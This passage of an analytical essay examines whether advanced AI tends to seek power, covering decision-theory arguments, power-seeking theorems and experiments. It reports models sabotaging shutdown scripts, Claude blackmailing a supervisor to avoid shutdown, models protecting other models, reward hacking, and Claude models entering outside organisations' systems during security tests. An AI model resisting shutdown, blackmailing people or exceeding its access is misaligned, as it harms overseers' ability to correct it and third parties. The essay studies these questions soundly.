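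None of the three biases is a bias towards power over people. An attempt to eliminate humanity could leave a great deal to chance, because nobody knows how people would respond. Sia might also face fewer choices in a world without people, since other agents tend to force decisions on it. Even a real bias may not make an outcome likely. A person who is asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

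When Gallow circulated a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, one reader objected that the even odds apply to complete plans, whereas instrumental convergence is about how plans begin. Suppose there are ten plans, each equally likely to be Sia's favourite, and nine of them start with acquiring better technology. Sia is then 90% likely to start by acquiring technology, even though the odds between any two plans are even. Gallow accepted that the number of such plans favours seeking power. He added that they also tend to leave more to chance, which counts against them, and said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the reader's example.

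However, the desires of a real AI system are not random. Bales and colleagues point out that human intentions, training material and technical limits will constrain them, so Gallow's negative results may apply to real systems no better than the thesis he criticises. His work does show that we cannot predict that an agent will seek power over us just because we don't know its goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may have little predictive value, because we often cannot tell which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. For example, a fishing boat gives more power than a library card to an agent that wants fish, but less to one that wants facts. He finds the claim more predictive for agents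 with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

### Money pumps

Gallow assumes that Sia maximises expected utility, whereas Omohundro argued that an AI would do so because it could otherwise be exploited. The standard example is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time but that together leave it worse off.

Suppose an agent owns a fern and has £30. It prefers a cactus to a fern, an orchid to a cactus, and a fern to an orchid, and it will pay £1 to swap any plant for one it prefers. A trader sells it the cactus for the fern and £1, then the orchid for the cactus and £1, then the fern for the orchid and £1. The agent now has its original fern and £27. After thirty trades it has the fern and no money, although it thought every trade was an improvement.

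This is an argument against preferences that go round in a circle. The theorem behind Omohundro's claim, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, needs more than that. An agent acts as if it maximised expected utility if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Completeness: between any two options, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
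- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.

The trade in plants bears only on transitivity, and even there the agent loses only if a trader exploits it. The agent might also see where the trades are leading and refuse the first one. Bostrom makes a similar point about agents with inconsistent beliefs, who in theory will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. If they do not expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or make it a rule never to bet, they lose little and save the effort of making all their beliefs consistent. The threat of exploitation therefore supports a tendency claim, and the strength of the tendency depends on how often somebody exploits the agent and how much effort it takes to become consistent.

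### Agents with gaps in their preferences

The completeness condition has attracted particular criticism. Someone may have no preference between holidays in Norway and Greece, and still have none if the Norwegian trip comes with an extra £10. Decision theorists call this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because someone who was exactly indifferent would prefer the Norwegian trip if it came with any bonus, however small.

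A gap in an agent's preferences seems to allow another money pump. For example, the agent has a trip to Norway plus £10 and swaps them for a trip to Greece, which it does not consider worse. It then swaps Greece for Norway without the £10, which it does not consider worse than Greece. It has lost £10 without ever acting against a preference.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that the agent can prevent this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up Norway plus £10, it would refuse Norway alone and go to Greece. It still has the gap, but it avoids the sure loss. This rule requires the agent to remember what it has declined, so its choices depend on its past as well as its current options. The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025) that the whole inference from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected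 utility fails.

Preference gaps matter for Omohundro's drives because an agent could have one between carrying on and shutting down. Its preferences would then give it no reason to use resources to avoid either.

### Some utility function fits any behaviour

Even if every agent met the theorem's conditions, there would still be a problem with what it proves. Gallow gives a short proof that, if an agent's desires can cover every detail of what happens, including its own choices, then any action is the best one under some set of desires. Those desires assign a high value to every world in which the agent performs that action and a low value to all the others.

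The same method works for whole histories. If we give the value 1 to every history in which the plant owner keeps trading until its money runs out, and 0 to all others, the plant owner maximises its utility. An agent that shuts down whenever people ask it to also maximises utility if histories in which it obeys get a 1 and all others get a 0. The bare claim that advanced AI will maximise some utility function is therefore compatible with any behaviour, including behaviour that shows none of the drives.

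Defenders can reply that the claim rules out a lot of behaviour once they restrict what the utility may depend on. An abstract example from Gallow can be adapted to fruit. Three labelled boxes contain an apple, a pear and a plum, and a fourth contains one of the three, chosen at random. If an agent values the fruits at 3, 6 and 9, the mystery box is worth their average, 6, which is less than the plum. An average can never exceed the highest of the values, so if an agent pays extra for the mystery box when it could have any of the others free, its utility does not depend only on fruit. Explaining the choice by saying that the agent enjoys surprises would abandon the hypothesis that it does.

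The hypothesis that a robot's utility depends only on how many chess games it wins can be tested in the same way. It is false if the robot lets people switch it off even though it knows it could easily prevent the shutdown and win more games. Omohundro's drives come from this restricted kind of utility. The theorem places no limit on what an agent may care about, so evidence that a real system has such a utility has to come from the system itself.

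### Do models become more coherent?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' preferences fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these descriptions to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, which had to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, to estimate the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

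To these probabilities they fitted a model in which each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and some random variation σ²(*x*). The probability of preferring *x* to *y* is then

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The better such a formula fits all the answers at once, the more coherent the preferences are.

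The fit improved as models grew larger. Larger models also gave more decisive answers, and their preferences formed cycles less often. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% if choices were made by tossing a coin. This is a success for the idea that coherence increases with capability, since the results could easily have gone the other way.

This evidence supports less of Omohundro's argument than it may seem to. Freedom from cycles is only one of the theorem's conditions. The questions also lacked a "no preference" option, so a preferential gap could look the same as indifference. A model could also rank outcomes consistently because it had learned a typical human ranking from its training text, without pursuing the top-ranked outcomes when it acts.

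*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examined how models fail at tasks. Its name comes from the "hot mess theory", which the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023. According to this theory, more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently and a single goal describes them less well, which is roughly the opposite of what Omohundro expects.

The method compares a model's errors across repeated attempts at the same task and splits them into two parts:

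error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. One that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. One that alternates between 11 and 15 has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 4, so variance accounts for 4/13, or 31%, of its error. *The Hot Mess of AI* calls this share error-incoherence. As the share rises, failures look less like the steady pursuit of a wrong objective and more like industrial accidents.

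The longer models reasoned, the larger variance's share of their error became, even after the researchers controlled for task difficulty. In a simplified artificial environment, variance also came to dominate as models grew larger. These results count against a forecast that mistakes on long tasks will increasingly point in one direction.

However, variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when the model has become less erratic. Suppose one model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 3, and a better one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2. Both kinds of error are smaller in the better model, but variance's share rises from 25% to 67% because squared bias fell by a larger proportion.

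The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues recorded one-letter choices between imagined outcomes, and *The Hot Mess of AI* recorded mistakes on tasks with a right answer. A chess player can prefer winning to losing every time and still blunder differently in each game. Omohundro's argument needs an agent that has stable preferences and acts on them reliably over long stretches of work. The 2025 results support the stability of stated preferences, while the 2026 results cast some doubt on whether models would act that reliably.

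Omohundro's account and the hot mess theory would conflict if they made opposite predictions about the same behaviour. To test them against each other, researchers could record which outcomes a model says it prefers, give it long tasks in which it could bring about those outcomes by departing from its instructions, and repeat each task many times. Omohundro's account predicts that the departures will favour the preferred outcomes, and will do so more consistently in more capable models. The hot mess theory predicts that they will vary more widely instead.

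## Theorems about power-seeking

Gallow asked what an agent with random desires would do. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019, in print 2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, had already proved theorems that answer a similar question about the ideal agents of reinforcement learning. They hoped to clarify a dispute between researchers who expected intelligent agents to seek power whatever their goals and others who thought that people were projecting a human trait onto machines. The theorems show that a tendency to avoid shutdown can come from the layout of an environment, without any human-like desire for power.

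### A robot with two doors

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. The model has four ingredients:

- States are the situations an agent can be in.
- Actions take the agent from one state to the next, sometimes with an element of chance.
- Rewards are numbers attached to states. The agent collects a state's reward at every step it spends there.
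- The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. A reward *t* steps ahead is worth γ*ᵗ* times as much as the same reward now.

A reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in total if γ is 0.9, but only 2 if γ is 0.5. A policy specifies what to do in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total.

In a simple example, a robot stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a cupboard, where the robot shuts down for good. The right door leads to a corridor, and from there the robot can enter a kitchen, a library or a workshop and stay for good. If the discount factor γ is close to 1, nearly all the robot's reward comes from whichever of these four rooms it ends up in, so it goes right unless the cupboard has the highest reward of the four.

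### Power as average achievable value

For a given reward function *R*, let *V*\*(*s*) be the highest discounted total that an agent can expect if it starts in state *s*. Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so they average over many reward functions:

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction in front converts the remaining total into a reward per step.

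Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In the cupboard the robot has no choices left, so its reward averages ½. In the corridor it can pick the best of three rooms. The highest of *n* such numbers averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so the corridor's power is ¾.

These figures depend on which reward functions are included in the average. If all of them rewarded only being shut down, the cupboard would have the most power. Moving to a state with more power is also not always more likely to be optimal. In another of the paper's environments, going north leads to a state with a power of ¾ and going north-east leads to one with a power of ⅔. With random rewards, north is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most goals.

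### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues count rearrangements of rewards to avoid relying on one particular way of drawing them. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the robot's four end states, one each. The cupboard gets the 4 in six of them, so shutdown is best in a quarter of the cases.

A reward function's orbit is the set of all its rearrangements. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements agree with it as disagree.

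The proof swaps the rewards of two rooms. If the cupboard has the highest reward in an ordering, swapping its reward with the kitchen's makes the kitchen best, so the robot goes right. Each ordering that favours shutdown gives a different ordering that favours the kitchen, so shutdown can never have a majority. The same swap works with the library and the workshop, so three times as many orderings favour going right as favour shutdown.

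Under the general theorem, if one action opens up a region containing a copy of the region another action opens up, the first action is optimal for most reward functions. A copy is a part with the same layout once we relabel the states. The theorem holds for every discount rate but needs a very regular environment. The theorem about shutdown applies more widely, but only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. A very impatient robot would compare only the cupboard and the corridor, and would be equally likely to prefer either. Turner makes this point with a similar example in his informal guide, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*.

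The more end states an option leaves reachable, the larger the majority of reward functions that favour it. In the video game Pac-Man, a ghost's touch leads to a single "game over" state, while a surviving player can reach thousands of others. Turner and Tadepalli suggest in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately. Some predictions of this kind are benign, such as Turner and colleagues' expectation that optimal agents in a room with a vase will tend not to break it straight away, because breaking it would reduce their options.

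The 2022 paper also showed that the agent need not be optimal, as long as rearranging the rewards can redirect its choices. A robot that picks the best end state only nine times in ten would qualify.

The original paper includes the caveats that learned policies are rarely optimal and that agents often cannot see everything relevant to their task. It conjectures, but does not prove, that far-sighted agents would gather resources at others' expense. As Thorstad observes, even an agent that wants to save whales would seek power in this technical sense.

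### Dreamland

Thorstad tests the reasoning by adding Dreamland, a place agents can enter but never leave, where they do only harmless things such as counting sheep. In a simple version, the robot's hall has a third door with twenty end states behind it. In each, the robot counts a different flock for ever.

There are now 24 end states. If we shuffle their rewards, the best one is in Dreamland 83% of the time (20 out of 24), in one of the three rooms 12.5% of the time, and in shutdown about 4% of the time. The same counting method that predicted the robot would avoid the cupboard now predicts that it will choose Dreamland.

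If defenders of the argument accept this prediction, the danger is easy to remove, because developers could build a Dreamland and teach their agents about it.

They could instead reply that any sensible agent would value all twenty flocks about equally, because they are so similar. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but the reply gives up the method of counting states. If the twenty flocks count as one end state, Dreamland is best in only one ordering in five. Someone could just as well divide the cupboard into twenty states, one for each possible colour of the robot's standby light, and "prove" that most reward functions favour shutdown.

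The second reply is more reasonable, because the differences between kitchens and libraries probably matter to more goals than the colour of a light does. But this is a linking assumption about what real agents care about, and the theorem is not evidence for it.

### A count is not a probability

Three quarters of the orderings favour going right, but this gives a robot a three-in-four chance of going right only if training is equally likely to produce every ordering. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some orderings may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. Suppose each of the six orderings that favour shutdown had a 15% chance of coming out of training. The robot would then shut down 90% of the time.

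In Thorstad's human example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would turn him into a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her, most rearrangements of his values favour a crime, but adding those options doesn't make him any more likely to have grown up a criminal.

*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) gives another example, borrowed from other critics of counting arguments. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible sums. Almost all the functions that get those 992 right get most other sums wrong. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail on new sums, but networks trained this way do learn to add. Training can very strongly favour a tiny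 minority of the possible functions. We therefore can't find out by counting whether training favours obedient goals, though the example doesn't show that it does.

### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to include training in the argument. They call a goal training-compatible if everything the trained agent does in training is optimal for that goal. Several goals can be training-compatible at once. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible with its behaviour. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

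Now suppose the robot learned its goal somewhere else and has never seen the hall or anything beyond it. Changing the rewards of these new states does not affect how well a goal fits the robot's training. Rearranging those rewards in a training-compatible goal therefore always gives another training-compatible goal, so the swapping argument works again.

In this version the robot collects the shutdown reward only once, but it can collect a room's reward repeatedly. If γ is 0.9, staying in the kitchen for good is worth nine times the kitchen's reward, allowing for the extra step through the corridor. If the shutdown reward is 8 and the kitchen's is ½, shutting down is worth 8 and staying in the kitchen is worth 4.5. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth ½ and staying in the kitchen is worth 72. With *n* states that the robot can revisit often enough, at least *n*/(*n* + 1)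 of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. For the three rooms, that fraction is again three quarters.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the goals compatible with it, that the agent cares a lot about the future, and that no state from training can be reached from the new situation. They invite others to investigate how likely these assumptions are to hold.

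The random pick is the hardest assumption to accept. It implies that what the agent learned to value in training can't be used to predict what it will value afterwards, whereas the network that learned to add applied its training to new sums. The result also doesn't cover an agent that experienced shutdown during training, because its developers could have influenced how it values that state. Krakovna and Kramar have identified a situation in which training might fail to prevent resistance to shutdown, but they haven't shown how often it would fail.

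### Turner's second thoughts

In May 2023 Turner added a note to his informal guide, calling the guide "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. His main complaint was that the guide gave a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do.

He had explained the problem in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The theorems treat a reward function as the agent's goal, but in training, reward is a signal that strengthens whatever processes in the network led to it. Rewarding a robot for picking up litter might strengthen its ability to recognise litter and its habit of approaching it. The robot need not come to value the reward itself. Krakovna and Kramar avoid part of this objection by counting the goals an agent might learn instead of the rewards it might receive. They still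 assume that the agent learns a goal.

In his 2024 essay, Turner went further and described his two papers on power-seeking as irrelevant counting arguments. He saw too little evidence that language models would become an existential threat without someone directing them towards a large-scale task. He had changed his mind about the assumption that trained systems resemble the agents in the theorems.

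### Power without counting states

Tarsney wanted a more general result, one that didn't assume an agent adding up discounted rewards. His agent follows a path through a decision tree. At some forks it chooses the way and at others chance does, until it reaches an outcome. It maximises expected utility, and its utilities are random. He makes three assumptions about them:

- No outcome has an advantage. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely set of utilities.
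- Nothing is off the table. Every range of utilities has some chance of occurring.
- The agent is almost certain to care about something, so it doesn't value all outcomes equally.

Tarsney measures power by the lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Position A gives more power than position B if it offers every lottery that B offers and at least one more. An agent with random utilities is then more likely to choose A, because for some utilities the additional lotteries are better than anything in B, and for the rest the two positions are equally good and the agent picks one at random. If A extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as a large sum of money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will take some risk to get it.

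This gives a better argument for survival than counting does. An agent that no longer exists can do nothing, so it has only one lottery left. An agent that survives can usually get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it also has other options. This remains true if we add twenty flocks of sheep.

The argument assumes that the agent gives up nothing by staying in existence and cares only about outcomes. An agent that dislikes disobeying people might shut down anyway. Tarsney also concedes that real choices rarely have this form, because nearly every action rules out something that another action would have allowed.

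### Four films in a hat

Tarsney proves that no overall measure of power can rank every pair of positions, including pairs where neither offers everything the other does, in a way that matches what random agents are likely to choose.

His proof works for three or more outcomes. For example, some friends are choosing between four films by drawing a ticket from a hat that holds one ticket for each film. Before the draw, you may either remove any one ticket or add two more for any one film. If you remove one, each remaining film has a probability of 1/3. If you add two, your chosen film has a probability of 3/6 and the others have 1/6 each.

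Someone who is easy to please likes three of the films equally and hates the fourth. If a good film counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, removing the hated film's ticket gives them an expected utility of 1, while adding two tickets for a good film gives 5/6. Someone who is hard to please likes one film and hates the other three. For them, removing a hated film's ticket gives 1/3, while adding two tickets for the film they like gives 1/2.

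Which option gives more power therefore depends on which kind of person is choosing. Tarsney's three assumptions don't settle this, because they allow a population in which nearly everyone is easy to please or one in which nearly everyone is hard to please.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem because it makes every possible lottery available. No agent that maximises expected utility would prefer a different position if it could have absolute power without giving anything up. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks his results are more informative about an AI system that could realistically come to control almost everything than about one in a world of many competing powers.

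Even then, the goals matter. Suppose you could pick the film outright, but only if you risked getting one you hate. The hard-to-please person would accept a risk of up to 50%, since their best alternative is worth 1/2. The easy-to-please person would accept none, because they can already be sure of a good film. Similarly, an AI system that expected to do well under human control might have little reason to seize power. Tarsney also does not argue that real systems will have anything like random goals.

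One agent can also gain power without another losing any. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering a pizza, and all of them are so deferential that they would accept any topping another suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

### From a theorem to a forecast

These results would fit into a forecast as follows:

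probability of resisting shutdown = the sum, over all possible goals, of (probability that training produces the goal) × (probability that an agent with that goal resists).

The theorems help with the second factor by showing which features of a situation give agents with many different goals the same reason to resist shutdown. Examples are that the shutdown is permanent and that the agent cares about the distant future. The theorems also refute the view that only a machine with human-like instincts would have such a reason. The first factor, the spread of goals that training produces, has to be measured.

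Researchers could start by training several hundred small agents in simulated worlds, changing only the random starting settings and the order of the training examples. They could then place each agent in the hall with two doors. Moving the kitchen, library and workshop around would help to show whether an agent was pursuing a particular room or just tended to turn right.

If training produced goals in line with the shuffling assumption, about a quarter of the agents would choose the cupboard. Adding three more rooms off the corridor should reduce that share to about a seventh. If the share stayed the same, the number of available end states would be a poor predictor of what such agents do. Repeating the experiment with agents that had experienced shutdown in training would show how much developers can change the result.

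## What model behaviour shows about the drives

Researchers have already put commercial language models in situations a little like the hall with two doors. Some models interfered with their own shutdown, and some resorted to blackmail to prevent it. Omohundro's argument would lead us to expect both, since a model cannot finish anything once it is off. But several rival explanations predict them too:

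- Ambiguous instructions: the model has conflicting orders and guesses wrongly which one matters more.
- Role-play: the model continues a familiar kind of story, in which a threatened machine fights back.
- Task persistence: training has given the model a habit of carrying on until the task is done, whatever gets in the way.
- Inheritance: the model learned by imitating another model's answers and picked up the behaviour from them.

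More than one of these can be true at once. A model could inherit a tendency to role-play, for instance.

### Maths problems and a shutdown script

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit group, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a version of the experiment that covered thirteen models. The models ran a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

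An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate of shutdown resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task lowered its rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) at Google DeepMind built a similar test in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* to find out why models resist shutdown. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version of the test and counted a run as compliant only if the model went straight on to the command that would shut it down.

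| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but told that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

In the other 93% of runs, Gemini often tried to save its work or submit its answers early instead of sabotaging the script. o3 and o4-mini complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs each.

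Gemini's written reasoning suggests frequent uncertainty about what the test was. In a third of the failures in the first version, it included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. The second version had far fewer failures, but 89% of them included this speculation. One of the researchers later compared the test to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player might well assume that the real puzzle is how to take the key anyway.

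Seeing no failures in 1,000 runs doesn't show that Gemini never fails, because a true failure rate of 0.3% would still produce that result about 5% of the time. The third version also changed both the priority of shutdown and the explanation of how to comply, so we can't tell how much each contributed. In their own test, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Palisade's clearer instructions worked less well than theirs.

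Thorstad adds that the maths task involved no significant harm, and that one study of one task can't support a broad conclusion. He also suggests that most of the results for the twelve models other than Grok 4 could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That seems too generous, because o3 and GPT-5 resisted about nine times in ten unless told not to.

### Survival for the sake of the task

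The DeepMind results are strong evidence against the idea that these models value survival for its own sake, but much weaker evidence against instrumental convergence. A model whose goal is to finish some maths problems has a reason to resist shutdown only until it has finished them, which is the pattern in the table.

A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post made roughly this objection, arguing that the models did follow the logic of instrumental convergence but gave explicit instructions more weight. In reply, one of the researchers distinguished a narrow form of instrumental convergence from a general one. In the narrow form, a model resists shutdown because it would stop the task the model has just received. In the general form, training has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. He thought the narrow form and instruction-following explained everything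 they had seen.

The reader answered that the narrow form is dangerous enough, because a model that works out afresh in every session that survival is useful will behave much like one with a permanent drive. To the researcher, the important question is whether people can control the goals a model has in each session. If they can, they can also add a rule that shutdown comes first, and the 100% figures suggest that current models will mostly follow it. The reader doubted that anyone could list every harmful shortcut in advance. A rule about shutdown would not stop a model from completing its task in some other unwanted way.

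### Blackmail at a fictional company

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments (2025), Claude Opus 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Thorstad recounts that the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Ambiguous instructions explain the blackmail less well than they explain the maths results, because explicit warnings in the prompt did not reliably stop it. But instrumental convergence doesn't explain it well either. In one version of the experiment, Anthropic gave the models no explicit goal and included an email saying that the replacement system would have the same priorities. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. Omohundro's chess robot would have much less reason to resist shutdown if an equally good robot with the same goal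 were about to replace it.

Some models wrote that they could not verify the claim about the replacement, which would be a sensible worry for an agent protecting a goal. Others asserted that self-preservation was critical, or invented an ethical rule that allowed it. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes, including a desire to survive, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

Role-play is a serious alternative explanation for this behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that the scenario put strong pressure on the model and ruled out other ways of meeting its goal. The paper compares a language model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly. His violence on stage is little evidence of what he wants or how he behaves at home.

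A 2026 study from the University of California found that models acted to protect other models from shutdown. This behaviour is also easier to explain by imitation than by instrumental convergence, since another model's survival need not help a model with its own task. According to Fortune (2026), the models may have learned this from human writing, in which people protect their families and even strangers. The researchers also raised the possibility that the models are generally averse to harming other agents.

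### Learning blackmail from a teacher

Anthropic later considered several possible causes of Claude's blackmail. Its behavioural training might have encouraged blackmail by accident, other parts of its training might have had a bad side effect, or its safety training might have left a gap. The last explanation fits Omohundro's claim best, because he expects drives to appear unless something counteracts them.

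Engels and Nanda (2026) tested whether a model inherits behaviour from its teacher in *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal research update from Google DeepMind. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the imitation stage of post-training, a model learns from example answers, which often come from another model, called the teacher. After this stage, Gemini 3 Flash blackmails in a modified version of Anthropic's scenario, while Olmo 3, a model from a different developer, does not.

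Engels and Nanda collected different sets of answers to the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training set, including Olmo's original training data and answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then trained Gemini 3 Flash, as it stood before fine-tuning, separately on each set. It blackmailed after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not after training on Olmo's data. The prompts were identical, so the difference had to come from the answers. Engels and Nanda also used Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 as teacher models, which supplied the answers, and students tended to blackmail more when their teachers did.

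For 540 of the prompts, a small part of the data, at least one of the two answers involved role-play. Using Gemini's answers for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce blackmail, and the opposite swap removed it. Engels and Nanda interpret this as a sign that Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play. However, almost every other swap they tried also affected blackmail, and using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts about refusing requests increased it. Role-play may therefore be only one of several causes.

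The experiment gives little support to the idea, which someone who believes in the drives might argue, that Olmo's answers suppressed a tendency that would otherwise have appeared. When Engels and Nanda deleted the role-play prompts and used Olmo's answers for the rest, the result hardly changed. The model trained on Olmo's data recognised the opportunity for blackmail only slightly less often than the others, and was the least likely to take it once it had, so a failure to recognise the opportunity doesn't fully explain its behaviour. The remaining Olmo answers could still have had a suppressing effect, and ruling that out would require a set of answers unrelated to ethics.

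Inheritance also doesn't explain why the teacher model blackmails. A drive that arose in one model through reinforcement learning could reach many others through their training data.

### Break-ins during security tests

In 2026 models caused real harm during tests. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each case the model was doing a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes OpenAI's July disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

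Anthropic judged that its models had been reckless, taking harmful actions while narrowly pursuing a task. It also found that they reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempts at concealment, no coordination with other agents and no goals beyond the assigned exercise.

The models gained access to systems that nobody had told them to enter, because that access seemed useful for an unrelated goal. Instrumental convergence predicts this, but so does task persistence. The two explanations differ about what a model does beyond its task. An agent with lasting goals of its own would have reason to keep some access for later, or to make itself harder to shut down. Anthropic found nothing like that. The lack of concealment is weaker evidence against such goals, since a model instructed to attack something has little reason to hide the attack.

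The differences between models are harder to explain by instrumental convergence. Anthropic ran eight Claude models through a simulated exercise based on the incidents, and the share of runs with a severely harmful action ranged from 12% to 82%. Claude Mythos 5 had the highest share, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, had 33%, even though access to other systems was just as useful to it.

Anthropic thinks that leaving out some exercises that teach models to respect limits probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour. It suspects that reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in how its training tasks are scored, also played a part. In another simulation, none of the eight models attacked an outside company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit such flaws attacked one in 38% of runs.

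Omohundro's qualification, "unless explicitly counteracted", could cover the improvement in Mythos 5.1. It covers the Opus result less easily, because those attacks appeared after researchers added training that rewarded cheating. On this evidence, reckless task persistence explains the incidents better than a general drive for resources does. That explanation is not much more comforting, because the models still entered other organisations' systems. The incidents also weaken one defence based on role-play. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, yet the effects were real, and a model playing a role can do harm if it has access to real systems.

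### Predictions before the end

Most forecasts of an AI takeover concern systems far more capable than any of these. The best-known case for such a forecast is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that AI systems trained with anything like today's methods will end up with alien preferences and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the book makes no predictions that anyone could check beforehand. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute.

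Barnett and colleagues say that a theory about how training works should predict something about the systems we already have, and that without such predictions it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They do not ask for evidence from an existing superintelligence. Millions of people use AI models every day, in situations that did not appear in the models' training, and rarely if ever catch them plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence because developers trained the models to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might also be planning to poison everyone, but that the idea is implausible without specific evidence.

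The book's online appendix lists some evidence, including the blackmail experiments, cheating on programming tasks and a chatbot's antisemitic outbursts. Barnett and colleagues think all of it fits a theory of "human drives" better than the book's own theory, since people also blackmail, cheat and hate.

The alternative theory, that models have human drives, needs the same scrutiny. It could fit nearly anything models do, because human writing contains almost every kind of bad behaviour. It does rule out some things, such as a persistent obsession that people don't share. S.K. offers a possible example in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, which is the fixation on spirals that some chatbots developed. S.K. also points out that human drives wouldn't guarantee safety, giving the example of Germans who supported the Nazis.

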